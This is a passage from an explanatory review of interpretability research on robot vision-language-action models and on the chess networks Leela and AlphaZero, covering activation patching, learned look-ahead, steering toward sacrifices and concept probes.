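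In a second task, "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements and "fast" neurons again made little difference. The arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done at each step, so the arm never had to finish the task at the slower speed. The neuron groups were also a little mixed, because the researchers searched for "safe" as well as "slow" and for "risk" as well as "fast".

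Häon and colleagues suggest that the robot's normal movements were already high and fast. They could check this for the penguin by comparing unsteered lifts with the high lifts in the training examples. They don't report how often steered robots completed their tasks, so we can't tell how the change in style affected task success.

Other interventions can severely impair a robot's performance. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on five vision-language-action models. When activations in one of them, π0.5, were replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the robot succeeded 81 percent of the time if the autoencoder treated each part of the coming movement separately, but only 3 percent of the time if it worked from their average. Yet the averaged version still reproduced more than 95 percent of the variation it was trained to copy.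 In most layers of π0.5's movement network, removing a single feature lowered success by at least 50 percentage points in 40 percent or more of the combinations of feature and task. When removing a feature makes a robot fail, we learn that the feature mattered, but very little about whether its label was right.

### Another task, or only another movement?

Grant and colleagues also tried to change what a robot does. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then copied them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. If the activations represent something like "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If they represent movements toward a fixed place, it should go to where the cup was in the original scene.

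The table shows simulation results. The middle column shows how often the robot's movements resembled the copied task more than the requested one, excluding near-ties.

| Model | Followed the copied task | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Without the edit, π0.5 completed about 90 percent of such tasks. The last two models followed the copied task little more than half the time, about the rate we'd expect if their movements were equally likely to resemble either task. Near-ties made up 60 percent of X-VLA's steps, so its 99.8 percent figure applies only to the other 40 percent.

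On a real robot arm running π0.5, the researchers copied activations between two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When told to move the toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 attempts. When told to stack the blocks, it carried the toy to the bowl in 18 of 26. It never switched tasks in 49 attempts without copying, and it switched once in 48 attempts with random directions of the same size.

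When Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air, so the redirection does not seem to have changed the robot's goal. They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why such robots often fail when an object moves by a few centimeters. Other researchers had already measured those failures, so their explanation is a post-hoc fit.

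The arm's return to the old position is also less surprising than it seems, because little computation remained after the copied activations. The researchers copied activations at every step into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer movement network, and on the real arm they also reused the random noise from the recording. The arm was therefore almost bound to repeat the recorded movements, just as the toy classifier had to output "zebra" once steering had given the horse a zebra's activations. Without copying, the arm reached for the moved object, so some earlier part of the model must track the object's position.

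A model's goal is more likely to be found in the part that reads the image and the instruction. When Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank, π0.5 completed only 6 percent of tasks in one collection, where the scene alone doesn't reveal what to do. Replacing the activations in the part that reads the image and instruction with those from a run with the instruction raised completion to 80 percent. In four of the five models, an edit at the positions of the instruction's words was enough to restore the choice of task, while random edits and edits from the wrong task were not.

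They also describe two studies from 2026, by Swann and colleagues and by Buurmeijer and colleagues, in which steering changed which object π0.5 chose. They argue that steering a single feature can't distinguish an object from its location during training. Moving the object would distinguish them here too. If the robot still found the object selected by the edit, that would be much better evidence of a changed goal than a repeated movement.

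## Does a chess network look ahead, and how was this tested?

On difficult tactical puzzles, a chess network called Leela chooses its move partly by using information about the move it would play next turn. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) call this look-ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, meaning that the network represents later moves and uses them to choose the present one. A network could instead rely on heuristics about the current position. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is often well placed, without representing any later move.

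Leela has to produce its move in a single pass through its layers, so it can't improve a plan over several steps as DRC, the Sokoban network, can.

### How Leela scores a move

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search program that explores many possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied only the policy network, which still plays well. A bot on the chess website Lichess that used a slightly smaller policy network without search reached a rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans. Leela's developers trained the network to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so anything that imitated the effect of looking ahead would have helped it during training.

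The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own 768 activations in every layer, and attention heads carry information between squares. The original version also took earlier positions from the game as input, but the researchers trained it a little further to do without them, which didn't make it weaker.

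To score a move, the network turns the final activations at the piece's present square *s* into one list of numbers, *a*, and those at its destination *t* into another, *b*. The score is

logit(*s* → *t*) = *a* · *b*.

The score for moving a knight to g6 depends only on the final activations at the knight's square and at g6. Anything the network has computed about the rest of the board, including what might happen next turn, can affect that score only if it reaches one of those two squares by the last layer.

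Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in a similar way, on the squares where those moves start or end. The output design suggests this but doesn't require it, because the output never reads a future move directly.

### A knight sacrifice, move by move

One of their puzzles shows what this implies. White plays first and has only one winning move. (Letters give the column of a square and numbers give the row.)

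1. White moves a knight to g6, attacking the black king on h8.
2. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-column in front of the king.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. Without it, White has lost a knight for nothing. If Leela looks ahead and the guess about storage is right, information at h4 or d4 should already be crucial when the network chooses whether to move the knight.

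### Choosing puzzles and altered positions

A network might solve many puzzles by heuristics alone, so Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, to find harder ones. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a known best line of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of no more than 10 percent and Leela gave each at least 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, since otherwise the third move might be unpredictable even in principle. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained.

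Activation patching also requires a second position to copy values from. When the researchers used another puzzle chosen at random, many parts of the network seemed important, which didn't help them locate anything. So they had a program try a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece to an empty square. The program kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the original best move below 10 percent but hardly affected the weak network's probability for it. Among these, it chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities the least.

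In the example, the program made its change at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A piece there could block the rook's attack, so the change matters much more to a player who has thought of the rook move than to one who hasn't.

### Changing one square at a time

The researchers ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how much this changed the log odds of the right move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

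In early layers, the altered square mattered most, since the two inputs differ only there. In late layers, the first move's target square mattered most, because the network computes its output move from that square. Both results were predictable from the architecture. But in the middle layers, the third move's target square also had a notably large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a 50 percent probability to 13 percent.

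For comparison, the researchers took the strongest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would reduce a 50 percent probability to 37 percent. This is a demanding baseline because the researchers picked each square after seeing the results.

The guess was only partly right, because Leela seems to store little of this information on the square the piece starts from. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Leela network and found that the information behind a move gradually builds up on both its starting square and its target. That supports the reasoning from the output design, but the finding covers only the move the network is about to play.

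The opponent's squares had little effect either, which is strange because the sacrifice works only if Black's reply opens the h-column. There are two possible explanations, both proposed after the result. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious in these puzzles. Alternatively, hiding the opponent's best reply from the network may not make it rate the first move any lower.

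### One number out of 1.5 million

Information about the rook move must get from h4 to g6, where it can affect the output. To find out how, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

An attention head computes a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each square draws information from every other square. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 entries was the one for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (h4 to g6 in the example). Vasil Georgiev, who first noticed the head, conjectured that its function was to carry this information.

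To test this, the researchers set only that entry to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. That is a large effect for changing one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention tables. Setting all 4,095 other entries to zero at once had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, changing the single entry had less effect, so Leela must often have other ways to use the information or not need it.

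The researchers also looked at attention patterns and found heads whose patterns resemble the legal moves of a particular piece, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They hypothesized that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from its *future* square. In the example, rook heads could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king.

They tested this on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move. They blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same information in the heads for the other two kinds of piece had little effect, although it involved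 roughly twice as many heads. Blocking information from a random square also had little effect.

This result would be hard to predict from the importance of h4 alone. The researchers labeled the heads by where they attend, and these labels predicted which heads would matter for a piece that hadn't moved yet.

### Reading the move two turns ahead

For the last test, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move in Leela's activations. Most probes look at one list of activations, but this one compares two. For each square *y*, it computes

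score(*y*) = (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*₁),

where *h*ᵧ is the list of activations at *y* and *h*₁ is the list at the first move's target. *U* and *V* are tables of weights, learned in training, that each reduce a list of 768 numbers to 32. The probe's answer is the square with the highest score. A second probe works back from that square to the one the piece comes from. The researchers chose this form because L12H12 compares squares in much the same way.

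They trained the probe on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. The paper's summary gives this figure for the whole move, but the detailed results give it for the target square. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the answer from the position by itself.

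However, a network with random weights is a weak control, because training could make other useful facts, such as which squares each piece attacks, easier for the probe to read even if the network never looked ahead. A stronger control would be a trained chess network that can't solve these puzzles. If the probe did nearly as well on that network, its success on Leela would be little evidence of look-ahead.

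### Which parts were predictions?

The paper presents the guess about storage before the patching results. But in a 2024 blog post of the same title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner recalls that patching was one of the team's early experiments and that the importance of the third move's target square was a surprise. The team may have got the idea of where to look from the output design, but they don't seem to have predicted this result from it.

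| Finding | How it came about |
|---|---|
| The third move's target matters in middle layers | Noticed in an early experiment, then measured on the filtered puzzles |
| L12H12 carries information from the third move's target to the first's | Noticed in the attention tables, then tested by removing one entry |
| Heads for a piece's legal moves help to evaluate its future move | Guessed from where the heads attend, then tested by blocking them |
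| A probe can read the third move | Suggested by L12H12, then tested on new puzzles |
| The opponent's squares have little effect | Noticed and left unexplained |

Jenner also writes that he was fairly convinced beforehand that such a strong network must do something like search, but much less sure that the team could find clear signs of it. The general conclusion was therefore less surprising than the details, which are better evidence that the team understood something about this network.

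The filter was also partly a response to early results. On ordinary tactics puzzles, the results were noisy and the effects were often small. They became much clearer once the team removed puzzles that the weak network could solve. According to the paper, the researchers chose the exact cutoffs by looking at a few puzzles and didn't adjust them to improve the interpretability results. However, they decided to filter after seeing weaker results without it.

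### Other puzzles and longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) repeated these tests on the same version of Leela and extended them to later moves. He sorted the puzzles by the squares where the first three moves land, numbering each new square in turn. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on another square. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares are different, and in a 122 puzzle, the solver's second move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

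L12H12 mattered a lot in type 112 puzzles and much less in the other types. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. No single head had a strong effect in type 122 and 123 puzzles. In some longer puzzles, especially those without checkmate, a different head, L12H17, carried information back to the first move's square.

Jenner and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. When the first two moves landed on different squares, removing L12H12's other 4,095 entries did more damage than removing the one they had singled out. Describing L12H12 as a head that carries information back from a future move is therefore accurate mainly for sacrifices, particularly those that lead to mate.

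Cruz then looked at the fifth move, the solver's third turn. Patching its target square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. The size of the effect depended on the last three moves in the line, in the same way as for the third move.

| Squares of the last three moves | Example with five moves | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| First two the same, then a new one | 11223 | strong |
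| All different | 11234 | moderate |
| Last two the same | 11233 | weak |

Cruz proposed this rule after seeing the patching results, so its agreement with them is mostly post-hoc fit. The rule held for the third and fifth moves and roughly for the seventh. It described head L12H12 less well. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the rule implies that the head mainly carries information from the fifth move's square, but the head carried information from the third move's square instead.

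The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe found that square only slightly more often than in a network with random weights. Cruz's seven-move puzzles were also easier, because too few puzzles passed the original filter.

His probes found the opponent's moves with high accuracy, so Leela represents Black's reply in some form, even though patching Black's squares has little effect. Nobody has shown how the network uses that information.

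### Does Leela compare different lines?

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search, which would require comparing several possible lines. A network could look ahead without searching by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line failed. To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz searched four million puzzles and found 609 positions in which it gave two first moves at least 30 percent probability each and predicted how each line would continue with high confidence.

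If Leela uses both lines, spoiling the third move of line B should make it more likely to choose the first move of line A. This often happened. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once, and the result suggests that it represents a later move in each line.

This result is weaker evidence that Leela weighs the lines against each other. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45 percent and all other moves share the remaining 10 percent. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and changes nothing else, B falls to 23 percent and A rises to 63 percent, only because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. This would happen even if the network evaluated each line separately and never compared them before the output. L12H12 did seem to carry information separately within each line.

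### Look-ahead or long patterns?

A commenter on Jenner's post offered another explanation for the knight sacrifice. Leela may have learned a pattern that happens to span several moves. It could learn from many examples that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the black king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-column. It could also learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a bishop that can return to h6 and block the attack.

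A network that checked this list of conditions would also need information about h4. Patching h4 would harm it, a head might carry the information to g6, and a probe could probably find the rook's destination. According to the commenter, look-ahead and a learned pattern would give different results only on combinations unlike any in the training data. Look-ahead should still work there because it is a general procedure, while a learned pattern should fail.

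Jenner replied that a continuous range lies between the two. A pattern might apply only to these exact squares, or also to their mirror image, to any column, to other pieces, and so on until it resembled a general procedure. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and notes that the same attention heads seem to help in many positions. Cruz found that L12H12 works similarly for third and fifth moves, which suggests something fairly general, but that it depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz says he can't tell whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

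The three tests are therefore strong evidence against heuristics that ignore future squares, but very little evidence against patterns that include them. The commenter proposed an experiment that could better distinguish such patterns from look-ahead. Developers would train a network to choose moves and to recognize forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the second task. If the network finds mates by following its own moves forward, it should still recognize that type. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow type of checkmate and was less sure about a broad one.

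*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) provides some related evidence. The researchers trained their own chess transformer and tested it on positions very different from its training positions. It consistently chose legal moves and often found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles, but it was weaker than programs with explicit search at variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The network clearly hadn't just memorized whole positions, but it could have succeeded by combining smaller patterns.

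### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

The filters used only the two networks' outputs, so they can't have created the link between the third move and its square, but they did affect how common and strong it appears. In 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece. The effects were generally much stronger in puzzles where the two moves share a square than in the others. The average of 1.88 mostly describes difficult sacrifices and may be far too high for an ordinary position.

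The altered positions also made large effects more likely. Each had to reduce Leela's probability for the right move from at least 50 percent to below 10 percent, a fall of at least 2.2 in log odds, so the alteration had to make a large difference somewhere in the network. This doesn't determine which square would show the difference, but a change that barely affects the weak network's output will often concern the follow-up, such as whether the rook's attack from h4 succeeds. Activations at h4 should then differ even if the network only matches a pattern that includes h4.

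Jenner's impression is that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and he notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The paper claims only that look-ahead plays an important role in many complex tactical positions.

At least one of the filters, the requirement that Leela answer correctly, doesn't seem to be essential. The researchers used it so that they would know which line to look for. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated all three tests on 8,648 puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. They found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. These were still hard tactical puzzles, so the results don't show how much look-ahead contributes to the rest of Leela's play. Researchers could test this by taking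 random positions from games, following the line the network itself would play, and patching the squares of its later moves.

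## Do look-ahead and chess concepts predict the move the network plays?

Neither look-ahead nor chess concepts reliably predict the move the network plays. Leela can represent a winning line, with its look-ahead heads working much as usual, and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if Leela solves it in its middle layers but not in its final output. They suspect that the last layers favor safe moves over sacrifices, and they tested this by pushing the network toward sacrifices. Researchers have also found familiar chess concepts in the activations of several networks, but that alone doesn't show that the networks use those concepts to choose moves.

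### A move from every layer

Leela's policy network normally produces move probabilities only after the last of its 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14). But each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activations it receives, so researchers can leave out what later layers would add and send the current activations straight to the output stage. This technique is called the logit lens. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela and obtained a full set of move probabilities after every layer.

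Training never required the output stage to work with middle layers, so these early answers might have been meaningless. The researchers tested this by having the layers play against one another. The Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, rose from 351 before the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

In one of their puzzles, Black wins by sacrificing the queen with a capture on b1. The table shows the probability, in percent, of each of three moves.

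| Read after | Queen takes on b1 (correct) | Pawn to b5 | Knight takes on b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 31.1 |
| Layer 10 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Layer 12 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 0.7 |
| Layer 13 | 57.0 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Layer 14 (final) | 36.0 | 36.1 | 0.4 |

The sacrifice was far ahead after layer 13, but the last layer put it just behind a quiet pawn move. The right move lost by more in most cases. Across the forgotten puzzles, its median probability in the final output was 15.9 percent.

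### Look-ahead works, but the move is wrong

The look-ahead tests covered 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles. In each one, the full network gave every later move by the solver a probability above 50 percent once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the line after it had begun. A comparison set contained 23,601 similarly difficult puzzles that Leela solved.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The network instead chose a quiet move, roughly one without a capture or check, in 68.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

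Look-ahead can work as usual while the network plays the wrong move. Suppose a sacrifice scores 3, including 2 from look-ahead, and a quiet move scores 2. The network would play the sacrifice, but if the last layer then adds 2 to the quiet move, the quiet move wins by 4 to 3. Cutting off look-ahead still lowers the sacrifice's score by 2, as before. This intervention measures how much look-ahead contributes to a move, but predicting which move the network will play requires knowing everything else that contributes too.

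A correct account of one mechanism can therefore give a wrong prediction about behavior. How often this happens depends on the positions. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the network solves 88.6 percent, and the published percentages imply that about 4.5 percent are forgotten. Among the harder, filtered puzzles, more than one is forgotten for every three solved.

It's less certain that look-ahead produced the solutions in the middle layers. With so many layers, one might put the right move first just because it favors checks. The researchers examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. Cutting L12H12's connection from the third move's target square to the first's made the right move lose its lead in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. Cutting all the head's other connections had this effect in 9.8 percent. Cutting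 the same connection in a second head as well raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 percent. These are minimum figures, because the information can take other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles, the experiment didn't show that the solution depended on look-ahead.

Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, this output gave a higher chance of winning for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose. For the original position, it gave an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for solved puzzles. So the network had information about the winning line, but in the original position neither of its outputs reflected that the line wins.

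### Are the last layers too cautious?

The researchers saw quiet moves replacing sacrifices before they proposed a preference for safety as the cause, so their explanation was fitted to that pattern after the fact. Their steering experiment was a new test of the explanation.

They first needed a measure of caution. Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, evaluates positions using hand-written terms for things like king safety and threats. For each layer and each term *c*, the researchers calculated

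preference = Σ (probability of move *m*) × (*c* after *m* − *c* before *m*),

where the sum covers all legal moves. For example, suppose that a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 50 points and a retreat raises it by 30. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.6 and the retreat 0.4 has a preference of 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 30 = −18. If the final probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the preference becomes +14.

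In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent or exposed its king. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats.

For each term and each layer, the researchers then calculated which change in the activations would most increase the full network's preference. They averaged these changes over the ordinary positions, without using the puzzles, to get a direction. Then they added or subtracted the direction at all 64 squares while the network solved puzzles. They chose the strength on a random half of the general collection, measured the result on the other half and repeated this for 200 random splits.

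Reducing the preference for moves that limit the opponent's threats worked best at layer 13, just before the final layer, where it raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. With one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the separate forgotten set, excluding the few puzzles that were in both collections.

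Directions for three of the four safety-related terms clearly did better than 50 random directions that went through the same selection procedure. The fourth, for the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers. When the researchers let the procedure choose among all of Stockfish's terms, it picked a safety-related one in every split, which supports the explanation.

The 71.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the network had failed every puzzle in the forgotten set and a disturbance could not lower its score. In a close case like the capture on b1, a tiny disturbance would be enough to correct the move. The comparison with random directions used the general collection, where a disturbance can also lower the score. To interpret the 71.7 percent, we would need to know how many puzzles in the forgotten set random directions recover.

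Many of the gains also don't appear to be solutions that the last layer had been overriding. In the general collection, the fixed setting recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. By these figures, roughly 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. Steering may have strengthened solutions that were present but never ranked first, or it may simply have made the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because their answers are so often aggressive.

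Sandmann and colleagues partly tested this second possibility by measuring how closely each term was associated with captures, checks and sacrifices, which begin the solutions to 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles. Terms with a closer association tended to recover a larger share of these puzzles (a correlation of 0.45), but three of the four safety terms worked better than this association would predict. Another test, which requires no knowledge of Leela's internals, would be to raise the final probabilities of all checks and captures by a fixed factor. If this solved as many puzzles as steering with as few losses, the steering result would be much weaker evidence about those internals.

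Steering in layer 2 worked nearly as well, and it gives more direct evidence that the final layer is responsible. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in the move's log odds appeared in the final layer. We'd expect this if steering weakened a late override. If steering had helped the network find better solutions, the improvement should have appeared earlier.

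The training method doesn't seem to require the mistake. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move. They suggest that caution helps the network in its training games and carries over to unusual positions where caution is wrong. If so, the steered network should do worse than the original in ordinary games. A tournament between the two could test this.

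The final layer usually improves the network's play, as measured by Elo rating. On solved puzzles, the moves read from layer 13 were right only 76.7 percent of the time. Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks, but the researchers ran their interventions on only one. They haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety, so they can't yet use that preference to predict which puzzles Leela will forget.

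### A missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues examined one mistake in more detail, using a newer Leela network. In this position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture on g7. It gave a third move, capturing on d7 with the queen, 26.1 percent.

The researchers used sparse features to approximate the network's layers, including the attention layers, which earlier work of this kind had usually left out. For each candidate move, they removed active features one at a time and kept those that most changed the move's probability. They then removed each of these to see which later features it affected. The resulting diagram, which they call a reasoning pathway, shows how information about the pieces leads to a preference for a move.

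Parts of the pathway for the checkmate made chess sense. The move works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't guard that square. When the researchers blocked three features from carrying information from d3 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8 to 23.4 percent. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook guards along a row. When they copied its activation from g7 to h7, which should make the network treat the pawn on h7 as protected, the probability fell to 9.3 percent. This is a good test of the feature's label, which came from the squares that activate it and passed a separate check against the rules of chess.

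Their explanation of the mistake involves a white pawn on g2 that has no obvious connection to the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7 percent. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6 percent. This second test almost repeats the first, because the feature is in the first layer and only responds to White's pawns.

The pawn protects White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues propose that the network gives too much weight to this kind of protection, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. Switching off the pawn detector lowered a feature related to exchanging queens by 37 percent, and they take this as a sign that the network now treats the queen as unprotected and favors moving it. But when they strongly suppressed the exchange feature itself, the probability of the checkmate rose by only 3.6 percentage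 points. Switching off the pawn detector had also moved a feature for threats from enemy rooks and queens from g2 to g7. Copying that feature's activation to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.8 to 32.6 percent. Both effects are in the expected direction, but together they explain very little of the 62-point rise, so it is still mostly unclear why the pawn matters in this position.

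The diagnosis also rests on one position in one network, and the researchers describe it only as a possible source of blind spots. The suggested cause, too much attention to defense, is the same as in the account of the forgotten puzzles. But the network's first choice here was a capture with check, which couldn't have been predicted from a general preference for quiet moves.

Researchers could test whether the explanation generalizes by collecting many missed checkmates in which a pawn protects the attacking queen. In each position, they would remove that pawn, making sure the checkmate still worked, and compare the result with removing some other pawn. If the explanation is right, removing the protecting pawn should have a larger effect. The comparison is needed because removing any pawn might change the network's move when the choice was close.

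Across many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced Leela's top move with the 100 that most influenced its second choice. The two sets overlapped by only 7 percent on average, though chance would give 0.17 percent. The overlap was 1.6 percent when the network was confident and 8.4 percent when it was uncertain. Leela therefore seems to evaluate its leading moves through mostly separate features, but the overlap doesn't show how often it overvalues a pawn.

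### Reading a concept and playing by it

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes to detect human chess concepts, including Stockfish's evaluation terms, in the activations of AlphaZero, the self-taught program on which Leela is based. Such probes don't show whether the network uses the concepts they detect.

The steering experiment on forgotten puzzles has the opposite limitation. It changed how the network plays without showing that the network represents "threats" as Stockfish defines them. Sandmann and colleagues calculated each direction from its effect on Leela's choice of moves, so a small step along it was almost certain to shift those choices as intended. But the prediction that this would solve puzzles could have failed.

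In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts are still readable in unfamiliar positions. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. It plays far worse at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, where memorized openings no longer help but the rules for moving pieces and the basic strategic ideas stay the same.

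The researchers trained probes for six concepts on standard positions that experts had labeled, then tested them on 240 newly labeled Chess960 positions. One concept was the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. The table gives the percent accuracy of their best type of probe, which uses only a few of the network's activations. For the last column, they trained new probes only on Chess960 positions.

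| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960, same probes | Chess960, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the center | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Accuracy fell for every concept, with drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three types of probe. Most drops were smaller than the "10-20%" in the paper's summary. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of abstract understanding.

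That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the results. If the old probes failed because they had learned patterns specific to standard chess, new probes trained on Chess960 should have done much better, but they did about as well or worse. This may be partly because they had few positions to learn from, but it also suggests that concepts are harder to read from these positions. It is also not entirely clear what the probes were reading. The researchers recorded activations for the network's chosen move, which is part of the network's input, so a probe for "advancing the a, b or c pawns" may partly have detected that the network was about to push one of those pawns.

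The experiment also shows why being able to read a concept from a network's activations is a poor guide to how well it plays. The network's playing strength dropped from grandmaster level to closer to amateur level, while most of the concepts remained fairly readable. Judging by the probes alone, one would have expected a much smaller decline. The concepts were also easiest to read in early layers, where accuracy reached about 85 percent. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15 of 18, much closer to where the network outputs its move. (Guessing would be right half the time if positions with and without a concept were equally common.) The later layers may have discarded the concepts, or they may have used them and no longer needed to keep them in the same form. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it only reads activations and doesn't change them.

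Editing a concept inside the network is a more direct test. Adam Karvonen (2024) edited the internal representations of the board and the players' skill in a language model trained on written lists of chess moves. Editing the board gives an unusually clear prediction. If a knight is erased from the model's internal board, the model should stop suggesting that knight's moves, and the rules of chess determine exactly which moves those are. The prediction for skill is only that the model should play better or worse on average, not which move it will choose in a given position.

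Similar tests would be useful for tactical concepts. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse features in MAIA-3, a network that predicts with 57.1 percent accuracy which move a human player of a given rating will choose. They found features for forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and for pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. These features are most active on the squares involved in the tactic, which makes them easier to interpret.

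The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the labels come from looking at the positions that activate each feature. To test the label "fork", someone could suppress that feature and check whether MAIA-3 predicts fewer forks but just as many pins, much as Hilton and colleagues made the CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws but not to enemies. MAIA-3 takes the player's rating as an input. When it predicts that a weak player will miss a fork, the fork feature might be inactive, or it might be active but have no effect on the predicted move. In the second case, the feature would predict the output poorly, for much the same reason that look-ahead does in forgotten puzzles.

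Human concepts may also leave out some of what a strong network has learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge. These concepts have no agreed names or definitions, so nobody can check them against expert labels. The researchers instead showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate each concept, and the grandmasters then got better at solving such positions.

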